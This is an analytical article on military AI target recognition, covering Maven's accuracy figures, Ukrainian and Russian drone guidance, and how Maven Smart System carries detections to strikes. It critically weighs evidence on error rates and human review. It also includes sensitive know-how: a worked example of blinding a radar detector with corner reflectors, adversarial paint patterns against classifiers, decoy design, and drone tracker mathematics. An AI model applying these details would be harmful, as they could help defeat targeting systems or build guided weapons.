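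Simpson blamed the training data. Collecting more is harder for the military than for a maker of driverless cars, because pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Developers increasingly use artificial images to make up for the shortage, but these can mislead a network, as Inkawhich's trial of DINOv2 showed.

### Where Maven's 60 percent comes from

The most often quoted figures for Maven come from Katrina Manson's 2024 Bloomberg report. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the report by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Maven was less accurate outside deserts, which dominated its training data. The tests took place in 2024 at the latest. Manson told Tech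 Policy Press that she visited the corps for an unclassified demonstration in about 2023.

The summary omits the sensor used, the number of images shown, the weather and the terrain. It also does not define "60 percent". The figure could be the share of objects that Maven found and named correctly or the share of its labels that were right, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

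If the model's 60 percent score is the share of objects it finds, analysts who check only its boxes can confirm at most 60 of every 100 vehicles in the images. If the analysts also search the images themselves, and their misses are unrelated to the model's, the two together will miss only about six. The real number would be higher, because people and software probably overlook many of the same vehicles, such as those under trees. How a headquarters uses the model can therefore matter as much as the model's score.

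The comparison also overstates the analysts' advantage, because it covers only images they had time to examine. If they can examine a tenth of the imagery, they will find about 8 of the 100 vehicles, while the model can process all of it and find 60. Maven's developers made this argument, as Manson recounted in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. They also had trouble judging their models because they lacked a baseline for human performance, so the 84 percent is a rare measurement.

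Manson's other figures show how much accuracy depended on location. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book (Kraus, 2026), reports that more than half of the detections were wrong in Somalia, where the project first used its models on live drone video in 2017. The models examined each video frame separately, so the boxes around detected objects flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using them. In the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower.

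In Ukraine in 2022, the models could not recognise tanks reliably or pick out objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had their contractors retrain the models. The scores then began to recover, though Manson gives no figure for the improvement. All of these numbers come from people involved in the project and lack a published method, so they are better evidence that the models failed in new terrain than of how badly they failed.

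### Camouflage, decoys and deception

An enemy can also alter a vehicle's appearance on purpose. A net breaks up its outline for a camera, and a net with metal threads also scatters the radar pulse. Parking under trees requires no equipment, and ATRNet-STAR's woodland test gives some idea of its effect on radar. The best classifier trained on open ground correctly identified only 27.6 percent of the vehicles among trees.

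An enemy can also attack the detection step. The constant false-alarm detector described earlier flags a cell only if its echo is about 22 times as strong as the average of 16 cells around it. If the enemy puts a metal corner reflector with an echo 100 times as strong as the ground's in one of those cells, the average rises to about seven times the ground's echo and the threshold to about 157 times. The detector would then miss a lorry whose echo is 100 times as strong as the ground's. Detectors that rank the surrounding cells resist this better, until there are too many reflectors.

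To fool a classifier, a decoy only has to resemble a launcher in the features that the network uses and the sensor can record. Ordinary vehicles sometimes share enough features with a target to be misidentified, as when Novak and colleagues' classifier mistook an HMMWV for an M113. In Ukraine, Maven's models also could not tell working tanks from wrecks that had lost their turrets, so they were no use for assessing damage and could have led staff to attack a destroyed tank again.

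Raising the confidence threshold does little against good decoys. In the previous section's example, the model found 70 of 100 launchers at a high threshold and produced 20 false detections, a precision of 78 percent. If the enemy adds 100 decoys that the model cannot distinguish from launchers, the model will flag 70 of those too, and precision will drop to 44 percent.

Someone with a copy of the model, or of a similar one, can calculate a paint pattern that misleads it. The calculation reverses training by keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the pattern to increase the error. The pattern may not work from another angle or against a different model. A second type of sensor is often the better defence because it can expose decoys. A plywood launcher has no warm engine, and an inflatable one may reflect little radar. The enemy can add a heater and metal foil, but each addition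 makes the decoy more expensive.

Published measurements of how real military decoys affect fielded models are hard to find. Armed forces have good reason to keep them secret, since an enemy could use them to learn which decoys work. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, lists camouflage and deception among the reasons models go out of date but gives no figure for either. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image recognition in 2023. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, published the paper as Pierson's personal view.

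### What a fielded system needs

Pierson describes the recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s as unreliable when weather, light or terrain changed, but considers the technology mature today and blames institutions for its slow adoption. That judgement rests mainly on two uses, detecting changes in an area and tracking objects over time, for which it is often enough to know that an object is a tank. According to the paper, targeting may require the software to tell a T-72 from a T-90, which takes detailed labels that are hard to obtain and keep up to date.

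One good set of labelled images can be enough for a prototype, but a system in service needs newly labelled images for as long as the enemy changes its equipment. Maven's team had access to several years of old drone video, but could not use it with the current systems. The team first asked volunteers from the armed forces to label new images. Their work was inconsistent, and some became so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. Commercial firms took over with mixed success, and The Wire China reports that NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. The labelled images also have to include negative examples, pictures of things that resemble a target but aren't one. Classification rules slow the work because they often keep developers from seeing the images they need.

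Retraining then has to keep pace with the war, but in Ukraine it took time that a force may not have in the first days of a conflict. Pierson complains that American approval processes freeze a model at purchase and wants the original authorisation to cover retraining. There is a reason for some of the delay, however, because a retrained model may recognise tanks in snow but do worse in the desert than its predecessor, so testers have to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones.

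Available computing power also limits what a model can do. A headquarters can run a large model on a bank of servers, but a drone has little room, power or cooling, so engineers may have to shrink the network and lose some accuracy. Sending the images back for processing avoids the problem only while the radio link works. Pierson therefore wants satellites to process images in orbit. In August 2024, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that even on the ground, Maven had slowed down as more people used it, because its computing capacity had stayed at the 2017 level. According to ExecutiveGov, Whitworth later said that the agency was keeping up with demand.

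The Pentagon found it even harder to install Maven's ship-recognition models on commercial drones, including small drone boats. The manufacturers preferred their own software, which they had trained on less data, Manson told Tech Policy Press. Some boats had only one camera, and sea spray on the lens could make the software lose the ship it was following, a problem that a test on clean, stored images would not have revealed.

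A realistic test requires knowing where every target is, including those the software misses. Organisers can arrange that in an exercise. In a war, analysts can check the detections they receive and estimate how many are correct, but they can't count the launchers that both they and the model missed. NGA has begun to formalise its checks. By 2025 it had written evaluation criteria and a standard model card (a document that describes a model), and had accredited two models, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation shows that a model met the agency's criteria, but not how accurate it will be in a particular place and season.

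### Whether recent models have narrowed the gap

Maven's models are probably now better than 60 percent. That figure is well over two years old, the Pentagon has collected far more data since, and experience in Ukraine showed that retraining on local images raises scores. Pretraining has also made recognition less dependent on labels. ATRNet-STAR tested both SARATR-X and HiViT, the network design it is built on. Pretraining on radar images raised accuracy from 86.8 to 96.4 percent under matched conditions, and from 70.7 to 89.2 percent when the frequency band changed. Larger radar models have appeared in 2026, after those tests.

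In the same results, pretraining helped least on unfamiliar backgrounds, where it raised accuracy only from 15.8 to 19.5 percent, and at steeper angles, where it raised accuracy from 31.4 to 39.9 percent. A developer who can obtain images of the right terrain from the right angles can largely avoid those conditions, so developers who collect such images first have an advantage.

The public evidence of improvement from Maven mostly concerns speed and volume. Whitworth said that in an exercise, one unit's targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). The software also helped analysts sort through 40 percent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. Neither figure shows how many targets the models missed or mislabelled. NGA's own page *GEOINT Artificial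 Intelligence* describes Maven's accuracy as high, and Pierson writes of models that outperform analysts working alone but gives no measurements.

Ship recognition is the best-documented recent effort. In 2023 the Pentagon began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and officials have since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognises a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that the programme had run into many problems and that its accuracy was still unsatisfactory, despite the enormous amount of data. Ships at sea should be among the easier targets, since they are large and have only water behind them.

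## Recognition on drones and in headquarters in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both put image-processing software on cheap attack drones, and Ukraine also runs it on the drone video that reaches its headquarters. The software does three different jobs, which news reports tend to group together as "AI targeting". Tracking means following a target that the operator has already picked out in the video. It does not require recognition, because the software can follow a patch of the image without identifying what it shows. Suggestion means marking possible targets for a person to accept or reject. Selection means picking a target with no person involved, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon system.

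The terms used in the war make these jobs hard to tell apart. Kateryna Bondar, who interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and drone makers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found in 2025 that Ukraine had no legal definition of "autonomous" and that its forces used the word for almost any unmanned vehicle. Sometimes the word refers only to navigation, not to choosing targets, as when a Russian security source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) said that most Ukrainian drones reaching Russia fly autonomously on pre-programmed routes.

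### How a drone follows its target after the radio link fails

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using live video from its nose camera. The link between pilot and drone often fails just before impact. Portable jammers cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. According to Bondar's study for CSIS, the video may also reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and in that time a lorry moving at 60 kilometres per hour travels 33 to 50 metres.

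In terminal guidance, which Ukrainians call last-mile navigation, a small computer on the drone steers it during the final approach. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module for this at $50 to $100. The pilot finds the target in a magnified part of the picture and flips a switch. A red square appears around the target, and the computer flies the drone the rest of the way. If the pilot does this before the drone enters a jammed area, losing the link no longer stops the attack. VGI-9, another widely used module, can also hold the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area, so the pilot can look for a target on the far side. While the link lasts, a VGI-9 pilot can adjust the drone's course towards thinner armour.

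Makers keep their code secret, but trackers of this kind generally use template matching, with the pixels inside the square as the template, T. In each new frame, perhaps a thirtieth of a second later, the software compares T with the pixels, I, at many positions near the old one. A common measure of the match is the normalised correlation:

r = Σ(T − T̄)(I − Ī) / √[Σ(T − T̄)² × Σ(I − Ī)²]

T̄ and Ī are the average brightness of the two patches. Subtracting them and dividing by the contrast keeps r the same if a cloud darkens the whole scene. r is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated patches. The software takes the position with the highest r as the target's new location and converts its distance from the centre of the picture into a steering command. At 100 kilometres per hour, the last 400 metres take about 14 seconds, so the software repeats this more than 400 times.

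The target grows in the picture as the drone approaches. In an image 640 pixels wide, taken with a 90-degree field of view, a six-metre lorry spans about 5 pixels at 400 metres, 19 at 100 metres and 96 at 20 metres. The software therefore has to keep updating the template. Each update can include a little of the background, and after a few hundred frames the square may have slid off the lorry and onto a hedge behind it, an error engineers call drift. The Fourth Law's module reduces the risk of drift with a neural network that redraws the target's outline during the approach.

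A tracker can also lose its target behind smoke or trees, or jump to a similar vehicle alongside. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press for *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that detection becomes much less reliable when the target is only a few pixels across. A 30-degree lens would show a lorry at 400 metres as 18 pixels instead of the 5 from a wider lens, but the pilot would see much less of the surroundings, and good cameras are expensive for a drone that flies only once.

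If the match becomes too poor, the software can hold its course and search for the target, or return control to the pilot. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't take back control or call off the attack, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the lorry. A person chose the target, but for the last few seconds nobody can carry out the legal duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

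### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

The most widely quoted hit rates come from Bondar's study. Operators at the front told CSIS that most missions with small FPV drones have a 10 to 15 percent chance of success, and that even highly skilled pilots usually reach only 30 to 50 percent. Bondar puts the success rate at about 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it.

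Those figures come without a count of flights or a measurement of the jamming, and some of the people interviewed make the modules. What the figures mean also depends on which flights the interviewees had in mind. If four drones in ten crash or lose their link before the pilot sees a target, and guided drones hit 75 percent of the time after that, only 45 percent of launches end in a hit. Success is also loosely defined. Operators expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target, and a strike that close may disable a tank without destroying it.

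According to the study, one or two guided drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine. This is consistent with the success rates, since a hit takes about eight launches on average at 12 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent. But the consistency is only weak evidence that the numbers are right, because the same people may have supplied both sets.

Few figures come with a stated number of flights. RBC-Ukraine, citing a Le Monde report of November 2025, describes a front-line unit's test of The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module, which guides a drone over its last 400 to 500 metres. The first ten launches all hit. A module with a true hit rate of 74 percent would hit ten times in a row about one time in twenty, so the test is too small to show whether the module is nearly perfect or only good.

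The available 2026 figures are inconclusive. Ryan Tseng, president of the American company Shield AI, says in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (2026) that munitions using its Hivemind software hit at least 75 percent of the time in real conflicts. This is the company's own figure, and it covers munitions whose satellite navigation the enemy has disrupted. Guiding them is a different problem from following a lorry through an FPV camera.

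Ukraine publishes much larger numbers. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Army of Drones Bonus program delivers results* gives 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, nearly 240,000 of them on people. *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far* (Oliynyk, 2026) reports the defence minister's figure for the period up to 22 June, about double the 2025 pace. Neither total includes misses or separates guided drones from the rest, so the increase may come simply from more launches. Nobody seems to have published a proper test of the module, in which the same crews fly with and without it in the same sector and every launch is counted.

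### Avengers, Delta and the headquarters map

Delta is the digital map on which Ukrainian units share what they know about the enemy. Soldiers open it on phones, tablets and laptops. Its streaming module, Vezha, carries live drone video, and the defence ministry's recognition software, Avengers, analyses that video.

A reconnaissance crew streams its video to Vezha, where software ranks the streams by activity, placing a moving column ahead of an empty field. Avengers marks vehicles and equipment in the video, in as little as two seconds according to Digital State, a Ukrainian government site. Several operators can watch the same stream and log what they see, such as a tank, a wreck or an artillery strike. Vezha then links each entry to the Delta map, with a screenshot and details, so that other units can act on it. When Bondar wrote in 2025, people still did most of the classifying and logging.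 Avengers therefore makes suggestions, much as the recognition models in Maven do.

The developers started in 2022 as volunteers, training models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads while Russian columns were driving through northern Ukraine. The roads emptied after the Russian retreat, and those models were of little use on drone video, where the angle, resolution and size of objects kept changing. The team then introduced labelling rules and a separate test set that includes tanks hidden in bushes, under camouflage and behind anti-drone nets. It also found that several small models, each for footage from particular drones, were more accurate than one general model. Blurred or high-altitude footage gets the heaviest processing, because people can interpret clear video from a low-flying drone without help.

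The first figure for weekly detections appeared in 2024, in the title of the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12,000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. That rate would amount to more than 600,000 pieces of equipment a year, far more than Russia has in Ukraine, so it must include many repeated sightings of the same vehicles. By August 2026 the system was processing more than 100,000 video streams a month and detecting 70 percent of enemy targets in real time, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry also says that automatic analysis can cut the time analysts spend searching images by up to 90 percent.

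The 70 percent figure is a share of the targets present. It probably comes from labelled test footage, since nobody can count the missed targets at the front. One ministry page applies it to all enemy targets, while another, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, applies it to military equipment. The difference matters because infantry are harder to spot than tanks. Neither page gives the precision, which is the share of detections that are correct.

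That omission matters more now that the same data is used to train weapons, because there may be no analyst to review a drone's false detections. The ministry has opened its collection of 5 million labelled frames to Ukrainian arms companies through a platform called Avengers Labs.

Recognition seems to work less well on the drones' small computers than at headquarters. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted, although the developers had trained the models on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, said its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty, and demonstrated it on images with a percentage above each vehicle. Those percentages are the model's confidence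 scores and don't measure how often it is right.

Delta takes in sound as well as pictures. Zvook, a network of microphones covering about 20,000 square kilometres, recognises drones, helicopters and cruise missiles by sound and usually puts them on the map within 12 seconds. It can detect a drone up to 4.8 kilometres away and a cruise missile up to 6.9 kilometres away. Each station costs about $500 and emits no signal, so Ukrainian forces can leave many radars switched off until Zvook raises an alert. Bondar reports that the developers need about a week to record enough of a new drone type's sound to train the software. She gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent, but it is unclear whether that is a share of the alerts or of all the harmless sounds the microphones pick up. If it is a share of the harmless sounds, most alerts could still be false, as in the earlier example of the rare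 launchers.

### What recovered Russian drones show

Evidence about Russian software comes mainly from wreckage. In June 2025 Ukraine's Defence Intelligence published the components of the V2U, a small Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) lists a Chinese minicomputer built around the Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia sells for robotics and computer vision.

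The module shows that the drone could run a recognition network, but it doesn't prove that the drone used one to pick targets. The V2U also needs computing power to navigate, because it compares its camera view with stored photographs of the terrain. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*, an operator could take manual control of the drone through the mobile network, using a Ukrainian SIM card. A person in Russia could have chosen every target for a version with this link, and the wreckage would look the same. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds that the models must have been trained effectively, which a circuit board cannot show.

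Later wreckage gives stronger evidence that V2U drones choose their own targets. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external link, so no operator could have picked a target during the flight. The drones reportedly ran YOLOv5, a freely available neural network that finds and labels objects. Together, these findings make it likely that the drones chose their targets, though a drone without a radio might also fly to fixed coordinates and hit whatever is there. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

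Some of the evidence CSIS cites is weaker. It describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2U drones left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones had selected the targets themselves, but V2Us captured in the following two months still contained modems, so an operator may have redirected the group. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings and fly as a swarm, but acknowledges that it inferred this from images.

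The best-documented case is a strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, cites Ukrainian officers and investigators as saying that Russian operators sent the drone, a cheap model called Molniya, towards a particular petrol station. The drone was meant to choose its own exact target there, most likely propane tanks, but it hit a wall. Its computer's memory was not encrypted, so the investigators could view the stored terrain images and examine code that, they said, showed which objects the drone was trained to attack. Such code is much better evidence of autonomous target selection than a processor or a missing antenna.

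The account still depends largely on Ukrainian officials. Reporters photographed Jetson Orin modules in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. If the officials are right, people decided to attack the petrol station and the software only had to find a tank within it, though an operator watching live video might have seen the student and turned the drone away.

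Most Molniyas have simpler software. The operator locks onto a target, and if the link fails, the drone homes in on a moving object that contrasts with its background. CSIS says this system does not classify the object, so it is tracking rather than recognition, though reports of AI on Russian drones often include it.

Less is known about other Nvidia hardware found in Russian weapons. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026) reports that the missile contains an Nvidia Jetson Orin. An upgraded long-range Shahed drone also carries an Nvidia module, but UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* notes that nobody has confirmed that the drone uses AI to change course or evade air defences.

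### Fielded, in trials or only advertised in late 2026

Both sides use tracking widely. According to CSIS, every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone has it, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the roughly 2 million drones it built that year. The share has surely grown since, but no public figure shows by how much.

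Software routinely suggests targets in Ukrainian headquarters, given the volume of video that Avengers processes. Target suggestion on drones is at an earlier stage. The Ukrainian company ZIR makes a module that detects targets from a kilometre away and can identify infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans, among other types. Labelling civilian cars could help a pilot avoid them, but that depends on which types of target the operator allows the drone to attack.

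Several functions exist mainly in advertisements. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, including one in which a large drone would direct up to ten smaller ones, but CSIS found no evidence of their use in combat. Shephard Media's *Russia claims to have developed AI-based aiming system for kamikaze drone* reports 90 percent accuracy for the Gadfly drone, which was tested on training grounds. The Fourth Law plans a drone that takes off, bombs a target, returns and lands without a pilot, but parts of that system were still being tested, according to Bondar's 2025 account.

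Drones have selected their own targets in combat, but how widely is uncertain. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that, in a one-off test about two years earlier, ten quadcopters sent out near Bakhmut to attack whatever they found killed two Russian soldiers. Ukraine has also tested self-targeting drones in occupied Crimea, and says Russia has been testing them over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Yet developers told Euromaidan Press in the spring of 2026 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because one of the developers meant systems that work reliably at scale, which would exclude a handful of experimental drones.

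The Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres, could change this assessment. A defence source told Rozouvan that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most with AI guidance and targeting. Janes' reference work on unmanned aircraft lists autonomous detection, tracking and engagement among the drone's functions. Neither Rozouvan nor Janes says whether an operator approved each target. If so, these strikes are further examples of tracking, but otherwise Ukraine has already used selection on a large scale.

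The Ukrainian ministry says that a person always makes the final decision to attack. But in its August 2026 announcement about Avengers Labs, it says that one of the most common uses of the models is to send an unmanned system into a set area to detect a target and "act in accordance with the mission logic".

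## How Maven Smart System carries a detection through to a strike

In a Ukrainian headquarters, the recognition software Avengers marks a vehicle in drone video and an operator logs it on the Delta map. The American Maven Smart System (MSS) covers more of the kill chain. Staff can use one interface to confirm a detection, turn it into a target, compare weapons, order the strike and watch the result. Most public knowledge of the interface comes from demonstrations by the Pentagon and Palantir, which show the software working as intended.

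### From the data feeds to a nominated target

The user works from a map and chooses which recognition models to run on the data in MSS. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

MSS hides data that a user's role or security clearance does not cover. This lets American staff share the map with allies, but two people looking at the same street may see different things, and a user may not realise that a feed is missing. Old data is also a hazard, because a friendly unit may have moved since it last reported its position.

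An analyst who accepts a yellow box drawn by the recognition models has usually confirmed only the type of object inside it, such as a launcher. Colleagues further along the chain may take "validated" to mean that someone has also established whose launcher it is.

Users can also switch a model off. Probasco found that operators in the XVIII Airborne Corps did so when they noticed its accuracy falling. In another case, soldiers saw that changing weather had made a model less accurate, and they worked with the developers to improve it. This safeguard depends on somebody noticing the problem. Users can easily see when a model draws boxes around many barns, but they may not notice when it stops finding launchers in the rain, because the only sign is fewer boxes on the screen.

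An accepted detection can then become a target nomination, a proposal to consider the object for attack. MSS keeps the image, the location and the supporting intelligence together, and the staff decide whether the object meets the commander's standards. The typical mistakes at this stage are in matching evidence to objects. If a drone and a satellite both see the same launcher, the list may show two launchers. If the staff attach an intercepted radio call to the wrong lorry, the evidence against a harmless vehicle looks quite convincing.

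### Ranking the available weapons

Once the user selects a target, MSS uses an algorithm to propose and rank the forces that could attack it. The ranking formula does not seem to be public, but software of this kind generally eliminates options that break a fixed limit and then scores the rest.

In an invented example, the staff expect a missile launcher to stay in place for another 20 minutes, and three units could attack it.

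| Option | Distance | Time to strike | Fuel | Munitions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher | 40 km | 5 minutes | Not a limit | 3 of its 4 rockets |
| Armed drone | 30 km | 10 minutes | Enough for 4 hours | 1 of its 4 missiles |
| Fighter jet | 210 km | 14 minutes | Enough for 380 km | 1 of its 2 bombs |

All three can strike in time, but the jet lacks the fuel for the 420-kilometre round trip, so the software eliminates it. To rank the other two, it might divide each one's time to strike by the 20 minutes available, work out the share of the unit's munitions that the attack would use, and combine the two numbers into a score, with lower scores being better.

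If time carries 80 percent of the weight, the rocket launcher scores 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35 and the drone scores 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45, so the rocket launcher ranks first because it has the lower score. If time and munitions count equally, the rocket launcher scores 0.50 and the drone 0.375, so the drone ranks first. Whoever sets the weights therefore influences the choice of weapon before any target appears.

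The ranking also depends on up-to-date inputs. If the rocket crew fired two rockets ten minutes ago and has not reported it, the software may recommend a unit that can no longer carry out the strike. It may also rule out the jet because nobody has connected a nearby tanker aircraft to the system.

A correct ranking can still put the wrong weapon first. If a family lives in the nearest house, the drone may be the better choice even if it ranks lower, because its missile is smaller and its crew can watch the house until the last moment. The staff estimate the danger to civilians separately, so they have to weigh that estimate against the ranking themselves. The ranking also leaves out the option of waiting, which an officer can always choose.

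The same approach works for larger plans. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Pentagon linked operational planning data with logistics data. Planners at Central Command used to combine the two by hand in documents and slides. They can now see at once whether supplies will support a proposed plan, and adjust it.

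### Approval, firing and damage assessment

MSS sends the chosen target and weapon up the chain of command for approval. Doubts about the target can get lost along the way. The model may have given a launcher a score of 70 percent and the analyst may have hesitated over it, but the commander may see only a confirmed launcher and a recommended weapon.

After approval, the software sends the order to the firing unit. In the exercise Scarlet Dragon 26-1, soldiers practised loading a HIMARS rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft while it received targeting data through MSS, according to the Pentagon. Direct transfer replaces retyping data between systems, which GAO calls the "swivel chair" approach. This eliminates typing errors, but it also removes a chance for the person retyping the coordinates to notice a problem, such as that they point to a village.

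The staff then watch the target through drone or satellite feeds, and MSS can store their damage assessments. Smoke may hide the result, and a damaged launcher may look destroyed. More seriously, footage of a burning lorry shows that the missile hit the lorry, but not that the lorry was a launcher, so staff who record only hits will count a mistaken strike as a success.

### How errors accumulate

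Suppose a strike depends on five steps: recognising the object, establishing whose it is, locating it, estimating the danger to civilians and choosing the weapon. If each step is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all five would be right for about 77 of every 100 targets (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Raising that to 95 would require each step to be right about 99 percent of the time.

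A single weak step greatly lowers the chance that the whole process is right. If recognition is right only 60 percent of the time, as in the tests of Maven that Katrina Manson reported in 2024, and the other four steps stay at 95 percent, the chance that all five are right drops to 49 percent. A wrong identification may kill civilians, but not every mistake leads to a wrongful strike. A poor choice of weapon, for example, may only waste a rocket.

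*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian-harm monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, shows how such errors might build up in a fictional attack. Software notices lorries at a disused community centre, detects a phone entering the area and translates a text message from it as including "launching soon". Other software uses social media posts, contacts and movements to rate how likely the phone's owner is to belong to the enemy force, and gives a score of seven out of ten. An analyst has three minutes to check the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the rating. A drone's recognition software then labels the people loading the lorries as men of military age, and the analyst urges an immediate strike.

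Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, says that militaries feed the output of one flawed algorithm into another, and that people tend to accept the results without corroborating them. The story shows clearly how this happens, but it is invented and gives no error rates.

People check the results between steps, which can keep errors from passing down the chain. CSIS concludes that MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". This is plausible if the checks are good. If a reviewer finds and corrects four out of five mistakes at each step, the error rate per step falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and all five steps are right about 95 percent of the time. The operators who switched off failing models show that checks catch some errors, but neither CSIS nor Probasco gives a figure for how many.

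Checks also become much weaker when the steps share data. Suppose a military database lists a building as an ammunition depot, but it became a clinic last year. An analyst nominates the building based on that entry. The staff, believing it is a depot, estimate that few people are inside and choose a large bomb because ammunition stores are sturdy. Afterwards, they record a destroyed depot, so every step has repeated the database's error.

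If one such record caused all five steps to fail together 5 percent of the time, and nothing else went wrong, 95 of 100 targets would be fully correct, compared with 77 when the errors were independent. Shared data can therefore reduce the number of targets with mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are harder to find because the steps do not contradict each other. Two reviewers who each miss one error in five will together miss one in 25 if they work from separate evidence. If both consult the outdated database, they may miss this error every time.

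In the Airwars story, for example, translation software processes both the text message and the social media posts, so if it mistranslates the local dialect, it may corrupt two pieces of evidence that seem to support each other. The analyst does not speak the dialect and cannot tell. The supposed threat in the text message is also why the analyst has only three minutes, so a single mistranslation could both create the suspicion and shorten the time for checking it.

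Palantir describes Maven Smart System's screens as sharing a live, synchronised view of the battlefield. This prevents misunderstandings between units with conflicting maps, but it also spreads a wrong entry to everyone who uses the system. Staff can limit the damage by keeping at least one check independent, for example by asking an analyst to identify a building from new images without seeing its entry in the database.

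### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for MSS's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the XVIII Airborne Corps began in 2020. The exercises start with simple simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Developers worked alongside the soldiers and revised the software in 90-day cycles. Probasco reports that with MSS, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the American cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

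Probasco doesn't say what "performance" means here, and later describes the result as comparable efficiency. The study doesn't give the number of targets per day for either cell, the time period or an error rate. It came from a formal collaboration with the corps, which shared data and gave the researchers access to its exercises. General Michael Kurilla championed the project as the corps's commander and judged the project's progress by the efficiency of targeting.

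The two staff figures may not cover the same kinds of work. The 20 people were in the targeting cell, while the 2,000 may include staff who supported the Iraq cell from elsewhere. The smaller figure also leaves out the companies behind MSS, of which Probasco confirmed at least 21. Even if only 200 of the 2,000 did work comparable to the 20's, the reduction in staff would still be tenfold.

Probasco reports no measurement of whether the smaller cell chose its targets as well as the larger one, though an exercise could measure this. Two cells that each approve 50 targets a day have the same output, even if one makes two mistakes and the other makes ten.

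In an early Scarlet Dragon exercise, an algorithm found a tank in commercial satellite images and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit, which struck the tank. The handover took 743 minutes. Later it took less than one minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour*. The tank was inflatable and stood in the open. It was a valid target for the exercise, but in a war an algorithm that labelled it a tank would have misidentified a decoy.

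The corps hopes to process targets much faster. Its targeting team handled 55 targets a day in support of one real operation, and officials told GAO that advanced AI tools could raise this to 5,000. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift, they would have more than four person-hours per target at 55 a day, but less than three minutes at 5,000. Army leaders also want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. With 20 people each making decisions alone, that would leave 72 seconds per decision.

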